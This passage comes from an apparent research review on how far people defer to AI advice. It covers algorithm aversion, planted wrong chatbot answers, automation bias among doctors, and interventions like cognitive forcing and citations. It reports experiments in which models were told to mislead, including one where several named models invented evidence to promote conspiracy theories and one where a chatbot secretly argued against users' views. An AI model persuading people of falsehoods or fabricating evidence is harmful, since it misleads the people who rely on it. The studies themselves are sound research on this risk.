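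*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined the full text of about 2.5 million papers published between 2015 and 2025 for changes in vocabulary, the density of technical terms and other features. It concluded that language models had had only a limited effect on research as a whole. This suggests that any change they had made to science by 2025 was modest, but it does not refute the evidence of narrowing, because a field can keep its vocabulary while studying fewer questions.

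## Experiments on whether people prefer human or machine advice

An AI system that misjudges the kidney finding does little harm if people ignore it. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists measured how much people rely on advice from machines, often by giving everyone the same advice and changing only whether it was labelled as coming from a person or a machine.

### Weight of advice

In the standard experiment, a participant estimates something uncertain, receives advice labelled as human or machine, and then estimates again. The weight of advice is the participant's shift towards the advice divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the kidney protein causes disease, reads advice that puts the chance at 60%, and revises her estimate to 32%. She has shifted 12 points across a gap of 40, so the weight is 12 ÷ 40,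 or 0.3.

The weight runs from 0, when a person ignores the advice, to 1, when she defers to it completely, as Zagzebski's preemption thesis would recommend towards a genuine authority. People rarely come close to 1. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite earlier research in which people gave another person's advice an average weight of 0.30 to 0.35, although 0.5 would generally have made them more accurate.

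The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is already close to the advice. If the reader had started at 59%, a move of one point would have counted as complete acceptance. The measure also requires participants to give an estimate before they see the advice. A patient who asks a chatbot what causes kidney disease usually has no prior estimate, so these experiments may understate how far they would defer.

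### Losing faith after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model. In three studies, with 361, 206 and 354 participants, the task was to use information such as test scores and work experience to predict how well business students would do. In two more, with 410 and 1,036 participants, the task was to rank US states by number of departing airline passengers. Before betting, some people watched the model make 10 or 15 forecasts and learned the right answers. Others made forecasts themselves, saw both sets, or saw neither. The human forecaster was usually the participant, but in one study was a stranger.

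People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. The difference was still statistically significant in three of the four studies when the first group included only people who had seen the model beat the human.

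People lost confidence in the model after watching it make mistakes in all four studies, but they lost confidence in the human in only one, even though the human's mistakes were larger. Inflated expectations of the model don't fully explain this, because people in the largest study who had seen no forecasts were just as unrealistic about themselves. They expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to rank about 17 right themselves. The actual results were 6 for the model and 2 for people.

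Algorithm aversion of this kind would work against lock-in, because people would quickly, perhaps too quickly, stop using a chatbot after a public mistake. But they would have to see the mistake, and a patient who reads that the kidney protein is harmless may get no feedback for decades. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see.

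### Preferring the algorithm

Logg and colleagues found that people who had seen no errors gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labelled as coming from people. The advice was always an average of earlier participants' estimates, so both labels were true.

| Task | Participants | Weight if labelled "algorithm" | Weight if labelled "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
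| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict one stranger's attraction to another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The result of the attraction experiment surprised specialists. The 119 researchers who predicted it expected, on average, that people would give more weight to the human advice.

The two papers are compatible. Before seeing any forecasts, participants in the 2015 studies either preferred the model or had no clear preference, so their aversion came from watching it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, which the paper never claimed to show.

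Some of the apparent aversion is also a preference for one's own judgement. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people and gave them no feedback. 88% bet on the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own.

In another experiment, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had received the algorithm's advice. Kidney specialists might likewise ignore a chatbot's wrong verdict, but they might also ignore the laboratory's paper.

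In most of these comparisons, the human adviser was an ordinary participant or a group of them. People who prefer an algorithm to a stranger's guess about airline passengers might not prefer one to the advice of a professor of nephrology.

### What the meta-analyses add

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is the largest attempt to reconcile the conflicting results, combining 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and do not think the task requires attention to them as individuals. MIT Sloan's press release about the paper, *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI system is more accurate, because they feel that their own circumstances matter.

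When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). When either failed, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations (0.37 to 0.63). If ratings follow a bell curve and one person rates an AI while another rates a human, the AI would get the better rating about 58% of the time in the first case, and the human would get it about 64% of the time in the second.

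People preferred humans to AI about as strongly when only one of two things was true, that the AI seemed less capable or that the task seemed personal, as when both were. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, which repeats the analysis without eight outliers, the preference for humans was 0.43 when the AI seemed capable but the task seemed personal, 0.47 when the task seemed impersonal but the AI seemed less capable, and 0.36 when the AI seemed less capable and the task personal.

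Several other features of the studies mattered:

- The preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for software, and in countries with low unemployment.
- It was also stronger when each participant judged only one adviser, and when researchers measured attitudes instead of behaviour.
- The preference for humans was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

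The difference between attitudes and behaviour is the most relevant to deference, because it suggests that people are less willing to act on AI advice than their praise for AI implies.

These averages are a weak guide to any new experiment. Even when both conditions held, the supplement's 80% prediction interval for new results ran from a slight preference for humans (0.14) to a strong one for AI (0.67). Every article on the supplement's list also dates from 2022 or earlier, so the evidence is about hiring software, service robots, self-driving cars and forecasting models rather than the chatbots that people now ask about science.

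*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, an American Marketing Association summary of another meta-analysis, reports that people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred it from humans, while people who only judged the advice showed no significant preference. For example, people rated health plans from an AI as highly as plans from a human, but were more likely to adopt the human's. The preference for human advice weakened when the decision felt remote or had little personal relevance.

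In the kidney story, the journalist is almost a bystander. The funding officer has to make a decision but probably doesn't have the disease. The patient has a decision to make and a personal stake in it, so might be the least willing of the three to act on the chatbot's word alone.

### Control, confidence and incentives

In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and argues that people rely on AI selectively and do not have a general attitude to machines. He thinks the important question is whether their reliance matches the system's quality.

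Some of the experiments he describes point to reasons for aversion that have little to do with machines. In one, people underused human and AI agents that performed better than they did, apparently because they did not want to give up control of the decision. Experienced workers resisted algorithmic advice partly because they expected to be blamed for its errors. People relied on algorithms more under time pressure, because it made them less confident in their own forecasts, and when they were paid for good results rather than a fixed amount.

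The evidence on whether feedback reduces aversion to algorithms is mixed. Irlenbusch cites forecasting experiments in which experience reduced aversion because people learned how the algorithm's performance compared with their own. Participants in the 2015 studies also had that information but still avoided the algorithm, which was the better forecaster. Irlenbusch also describes "algorithmic credulity", a greater tendency to follow poor advice if it comes from an algorithm, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people were generally averse to algorithms.

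The survey is selective. Irlenbusch discloses that he used Google's NotebookLM to search for and summarise papers, so his selection could be biased towards well-known work, as AI-generated reading lists have been in tests.

### Labels, conversations and behaviour

Labelling advice as human or AI is a poor substitute for using a real adviser, partly because participants may not believe the label. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), an experiment on computing education, 23 of the 50 participants who were told that their feedback came from a human teaching assistant did not believe it. Such doubts can hide a real preference, because the experiment is then partly comparing advice labelled as AI with advice that participants suspect came from AI.

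Readers may also pay little attention to the source once they have a text to judge. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), people read health dialogues written by an AI system. About 62% recognised that AI was involved and 28% thought both speakers were human, but the two groups gave almost identical credibility ratings.

The gap between preference and behaviour is clearer in real conversations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or a human adviser before deciding how to donate. Participants preferred the model's advice, but the donations of those who received it did not differ from those of people who had talked to a human or received no advice. Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed the adviser was human, but excluding the doubters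 did not change the main results. A donation depends on values as well as facts, though, so someone who will not change a donation might still accept a chatbot's account of what causes a disease.

An experiment with current AI tools found that a personal AI influenced people about as much as a human expert did, and that a company's AI influenced them somewhat more. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revised forecasts after advice from a personal AI, a company's AI or a human expert. On average, they gave the personal AI's advice a weight of 0.41 and the expert's 0.44. In a statistical model fitted to all the forecasts together, the weight was 0.55 for both and 0.65 for the company's AI. When people saw two recommendations at once, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

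Those figures are close to the stricter threshold in the lock-in model, above which people trust the AI's belief more than their own. When a person and an AI are equally confident, this threshold is a weight of 0.5. The measured averages fall on both sides of it, depending on the experiment and the method of calculation. Individual participants also differed widely. In the photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues, the weights had an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so some participants hardly changed their estimates while others moved most or all of the way to the advice.

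### AI against scientific authorities

A question like whether a protein causes kidney disease seems to favour AI on several of these counts. The answer is the same for everybody, so personal fit hardly matters, and nobody gives up control of a decision by asking. However, whether the AI seems more capable depends on the alternative, as people may trust it over a neighbour but not over a medical research institute. The question also becomes personal when a patient asks whether to change treatment.

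Beckmann, Link and Bachl (2025), in *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, compared arguments for flu vaccination from ChatGPT with arguments from German health authorities, including the Robert Koch Institute and STIKO, the committee that issues the country's vaccination recommendations. In their first study, 294 people read four arguments from ChatGPT and four from the authorities without learning who had written them. Participants rated the authorities' arguments as stronger and more correct overall, although the difference in correctness was small and ChatGPT's arguments varied more in quality.

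A follow-up experiment with 1,029 people found that naming the source widened the experts' advantage. According to a summary by SciCommBites, arguments labelled as ChatGPT's received the lowest ratings, and labelling an argument as joint work by experts and AI did not help. The experts' advantage was larger among people who trusted science or STIKO more, but trust in AI did not affect it.

This is good evidence that a chatbot does not automatically outrank a respected scientific body, at least among Germans reading about vaccines. The ChatGPT arguments came from an early version, and a newer model might write better ones. More importantly, the chatbot and the authorities agreed. In the kidney story, the official bodies would probably repeat the textbook too, so a public that trusted them over the chatbot would still reject the finding. The laboratory needs people to consider its evidence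 when the chatbot dismisses it, and none of these experiments set an AI's verdict against a named scientist with a new result.

The content of the advice may matter more than the adviser. In an experiment reported in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, people trusted a human nurse more than an AI one, but how intuitive the advice seemed influenced them most. If the same is true of scientific claims, patients will accept a partly familiar explanation more readily than a surprising one, whether it comes from a chatbot or a doctor.

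## Experiments on whether people follow an AI system that is wrong

Researchers who study deference plant errors in the advice people receive, because they cannot tell from people's beliefs who deferred if all the advice is correct. Suppose two patients each ask a chatbot ten medical questions and it answers all ten correctly. One patient checks every answer against other sources before accepting it, and the other accepts all ten without thinking. Both end up with the same beliefs. If the chatbot gets one answer wrong, the careful patient will probably reject it and the other will not.

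People who follow a planted error aren't necessarily careless, since even an adviser worth following is sometimes wrong. To judge whether they relied on the system too much, we also need to know how well they do without it and whether they could have found out how reliable it was.

### Puzzles with planted answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. Everyone tried to solve seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Most participants could consult a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and was built into the survey. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one,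 chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. People with the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. In the third experiment, some participants also earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table gives the share of puzzles people solved, including puzzles on which they had a chatbot but didn't open it.

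| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without payment and feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

News reports say that people followed either 80% or 73% of the chatbot's wrong answers. The first figure is rounded from 79.8% in the first experiment, and the second from 73.2% across all three experiments. Both count only the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot. If we include the others, people in the first experiment gave the planted wrong answer about 42% of the time. Some of them would have made the same mistake unaided, since the planted answer was the tempting one and people without a chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. The fall from that level to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong is a better measure of the harm.

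Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, where a person uses a tool such as a calculator to help with their own reasoning. But the experiments recorded participants' answers and not how closely they scrutinised the chatbot's output, so a participant who studied its explanation and found it convincing still counted as having surrendered.

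They also point out that surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy. In their first experiment, even a chatbot that was wrong half the time slightly improved accuracy. People who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged across the cases where it was right and wrong, compared with 46% for people who did not. Confidence rose more than accuracy, from 65% to 77%.

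Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. But as the table shows, these participants still did much worse with a wrong chatbot than with none. They received the money and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which helped. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested a 30-second time limit. It made little difference to how often people followed wrong answers, but it made those who rejected one less likely to find the right answer.

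Across the experiments, people who did well on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, while people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A patient who has read one surprising paper and forty years of reviews that contradict it might reasonably say she doesn't know what to believe. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) measured whether a chatbot makes people less willing to say so, which Shaw and Nave did not measure.

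Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers expected such details to be largely missing from the text that models learn from, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered the questions incorrectly.

In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could ask it for advice. Among all participants with no money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with access to AI advice. In the only experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents these three results together, but they do not all come from the same participants. In the confidence experiment,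 people without AI were more willing to guess, so the share of questions declined fell only from 17% to 1%.

The advice affected people even when they had not asked for it. When it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results, the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

Marcoccia and colleagues also paid people 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and did neither if they declined to answer. When the researchers reminded participants of this before every question, people with AI asked for advice less often and answered 16% of the questions correctly instead of 11%. But they declined to answer only 8%, compared with 41% for people who faced the same stakes without AI. This works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and 3 cents without it.

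Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on the AI cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants had little way of knowing this. Many had probably found chatbots good at trivia, and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered five of the six film questions correctly. Relying on the AI may therefore have been a reasonable mistake. Still, people with AI gave fewer correct answers in total, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right.

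### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

People might defer less to an AI system once they have had time to learn that it is often wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* with questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say when it would be half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine, but the AI adviser sometimes had to argue for day five.

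Each participant answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to defend a particular answer. Depending on the group, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four discussions. In the last discussion, it always disagreed with the participant.

When participants got no feedback and the last question was the one they felt least sure about, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of them, and one that had always been right persuaded 90%. Jones and colleagues then made the test harder by choosing a question that the participant had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average). Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong talked 48% of participants out of their correct answer, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right,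 a difference that could be due to chance. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 21%, and the one that had always been right persuaded 67%.

People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the early discussions, they were more likely to reject false answers than true ones. But this didn't make them more sceptical of the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In another experiment, people agreed with the language model in 83% of all discussions and with human advisers in 65%, but the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge. Trust in the AI was high from the start and fell when people had evidence of its mistakes.

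Much of the AI's influence evidently came from its arguments. On the questions that participants had answered correctly and confidently, it persuaded 42% of them when it could discuss the question, but only 17% when it just displayed an answer. True answers had little advantage over false ones among people who were 50% sure of their own view, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points among those who were 90% sure. High confidence gives limited protection, however, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

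Three of the four experiments used psychology students, none paid people for accuracy, and all measured opinions immediately after a conversation of at most five minutes. The persuasion rates might be lower among people with more reason to care about the answer. The effect of feedback probably applies more widely, but feedback on a new scientific claim is rarely as quick as it was in these experiments.

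### Doctors with faulty advice

Professionals have more knowledge to help them catch an error, and they are responsible for the outcome. Researchers who study whether professionals still follow bad advice usually call the problem automation bias.

A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, each doctor worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, and those exposed to flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning despite their training. Because both groups had AI, some of the gap may come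 from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other.

According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a study of 223 health professionals found that correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than those they made without advice. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often, and that explanations from an AI system did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in its errors.

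Automation bias in medicine is older than chatbots. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published an experiment in 2023 in which 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of scans that the radiologists put in the right category:

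| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience therefore gave the radiologists some protection, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment, in which the share of cancers that a typical reader found fell from 71% to 39% when an AI system wrongly indicated that there was none. Eye tracking showed that the readers also spent less time looking at the cancers, which may help explain how wrong suggestions mislead them.

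Doctors seem less dependent on AI in at least one real clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors saw patients with the help of a chatbot's assessment. The researchers did little better than chance when they guessed from the doctors' notes who had received this help, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial had no planted errors, so it cannot show what the doctors would have done with bad advice.

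General expertise may also protect people less than experience with the particular task. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at first, but were no better at resisting the AI. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were better at resisting it.

In all of these studies, the participants' expertise should have helped them see that the AI was wrong. In the kidney story, expertise would make the error harder to see. A nephrologist learned the textbook view in medical school and has relied on it ever since, so she would already agree with a chatbot that dismisses the new finding. She might accept this error even if she caught many others that a patient would miss.

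### Arguing about conspiracy theories

Beliefs about the world may be harder to change than answers to puzzles. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated how likely it was to be true, and discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false according to an automated fact-check.

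The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When it argued for a theory, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and when it argued against one, belief fell by 12.1 points. The difference in size was not statistically significant. Standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions, so on average arguing for the truth had no clear advantage. Large changes in belief, however, were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while only 7% of those who heard arguments for one moved that far towards it.

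Costello and colleagues found that a short instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. With the instruction, its arguments for the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote a theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

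The fourth experiment compared newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theories when told to, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. When told to raise belief, GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a model that is much harder to use to promote these theories.

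Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, the AI had a second conversation with the participants it had misled and rebutted its own false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. This is good evidence that people don't cling to whatever an AI first tells them, although the correction came immediately and from the same kind of source.

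People may change their minds in these conversations more because of the evidence than because they respect AI. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied how a model argued against conspiracy theories. The model's effect fell sharply when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments, but not when they warned participants that it would try to persuade them. This looks less like deference than the puzzle results do, since people were responding to reasons. But few could check the model's facts during the conversation, so most still had to trust the model on each one.

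The effects on what people would post publicly were less even. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, arguments against a theory reduced the share of participants willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points, while arguments for a theory raised that share by at most 9 points. If the same is true of new scientific findings, a chatbot that dismissed a finding would discourage people from writing about it more than a chatbot that supported it would encourage them, and the next model would have less text about the finding to learn from. The difference may only reflect caution about posting claims that could be false, but that caution would also apply to surprising findings.

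Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI changed more minds than champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Hidden persuasion seems much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their position on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after one conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. This counts against the fear that everyday chatbot use slowly changes people's beliefs without their noticing, at least on a political question where they already have a view.

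### How close this comes to a new scientific claim

In one respect, these experiments probably understate how much people defer to an AI system about science. A participant can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle with a minute's thought, and can work backwards from day ten to find when the sourdough starter was half the size, but a patient cannot work out what a kidney protein does. She also has no reason to be confident in her own view, and in the study by Jones and colleagues, people who lacked confidence were the easiest to persuade.

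In some respects the experiments probably overstate how readily people follow an AI system that is wrong. Participants had little to gain or lose and usually had only a few minutes, while a patient can wait, read further and ask a doctor. The researchers also told the models to give wrong answers, and in several experiments to argue for them as persuasively as they could. A chatbot that repeats a textbook's error might add that the evidence is limited, and a patient might believe the claim less firmly.

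Conspiracy theories, like the kidney finding, contradict the accepted view. The finding that AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories may therefore be the most relevant result here, though it also looks the most reassuring. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested this on theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, while new information was still coming out. The paper notes that some unfolding events may involve real conspiracies, and expresses the hope that AI would fail to persuade people otherwise if there was relevant evidence. For the kidney finding, that evidence is one paper, against which the chatbot can accurately quote forty years of reviews.

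The accuracy instruction would not help in that case either. It worked on GPT-4o because the model had learned enough about the theories to tell which claims were false. A model that had learned that the protein is harmless would follow the same instruction by repeating the textbook. The corrections also depended on researchers who already knew which claims were false and could tell participants within minutes. Somebody would have to repeat the laboratory's experiment before a wrong verdict on the kidney finding could be corrected.

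## Trials of ways to keep people checking

People rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when money and immediate feedback gave them a reason to check. Chatbot users rarely get either, so researchers have also tried changing how answers appear on the screen. A useful change makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting many right ones, and is quick enough that they keep using it.

### Making people think before they accept

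Cognitive forcing means interrupting people before they accept a machine's advice, for example by hiding the advice until they have given their own answer. The approach comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and deliberate pauses in the same way. According to a summary of older studies in *AI Watchdog* (2026), it reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made one-off decisions. But in a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

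*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a simple method on 129 students in a data science course. The students drafted a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1, four of them sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion, for example, recommended an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. All the students had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

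Having to give reasons cut acceptance of the flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Students accepted 81% of the sound suggestions without the requirement and 86% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students who did not accept everything, the requirement raised the median time for all eight decisions from about two minutes to about five.

Students often gave shallow reasons for accepting flawed suggestions, such as "stronger evidence" or "worth adding". Those who rejected the suggestion that contained faulty logic usually identified the fault, but they often dismissed other flawed suggestions as merely unnecessary. The funding officer in the kidney story could meet the same requirement by writing only "conflicts with established evidence".

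The type of question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed reduced it less, and asking both kinds was no better and possibly worse. Yet users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that relied on user ratings might choose the less effective design.

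Asking doctors for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's had no clear advantage in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, some giving their own analysis before they saw the AI's and others seeing the AI's first. The doctors who went first scored 82% on average and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. They also took about a minute less per case, although that difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

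The trial had no planted errors, so it cannot show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. But when the doctor went first, the doctor's answer apparently influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A nephrologist who entered the textbook explanation of a kidney disease might get the same explanation back as a second opinion. A program could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has given its own.

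### Why explanations and links can mislead

A language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, even though an explanation should help people judge the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT justify both the right and the wrong answer to each of a set of difficult factual questions. They showed 308 people one answer per question, with or without the explanation and with or without three links to real and mostly accurate sources. The table gives the share of answers people agreed with.

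| Shown with the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help. Explanations raised agreement whether the AI was right or wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the explanations for right answers 5.52 on average and those for wrong answers 5.51, so they evidently could not tell good explanations from bad ones.

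People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations were inconsistent, so the particular questions may account for some of the gap. But the result fits five older experiments that *AI Watchdog* summarises, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. A reader needs only simple arithmetic to check the Brazilian figures, but would need a laboratory to check an explanation of what a kidney protein does.

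Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with the AI's right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources increased the average time per question from 0.9 to 1.4 minutes. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for people who had links but did not click. People who click may be more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

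Citations can raise trust even if nobody reads them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random, and trust was lower when people checked them. An unread citation apparently signals that somebody else could check the answer. Merely mentioning research or experts may have a similar effect, and chatbots do this often. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, found that 31.9% of the answers in their main sample of real conversations invoked an outside authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

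People who check may check in the wrong place. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but those who trusted the chatbot most tended to ask it again instead of consulting an outside source.

The chatbot could mislead even a careful patient about the kidney protein. It would probably link to real textbooks and reviews that support its answer. Reading them would make her more confident in the error unless one of the links led to the new paper.

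### Showing doubt and asking other systems

Expressions of doubt can help a great deal when they accompany wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI had to find and place it. From the AI's messages, 210 participants judged whether it had chosen the right piece. With its ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices and did no better than chance at telling right from wrong. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece, plus an expression of doubt on turns where they knew the AI was wrong. Participants then accepted only 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

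A real AI system does not have a list of its own mistakes. When Poelitz and colleagues placed the doubts according to the model's uncertainty estimates, participants followed the doubts but did not make better decisions. The estimates were only slightly better than chance at identifying errors.

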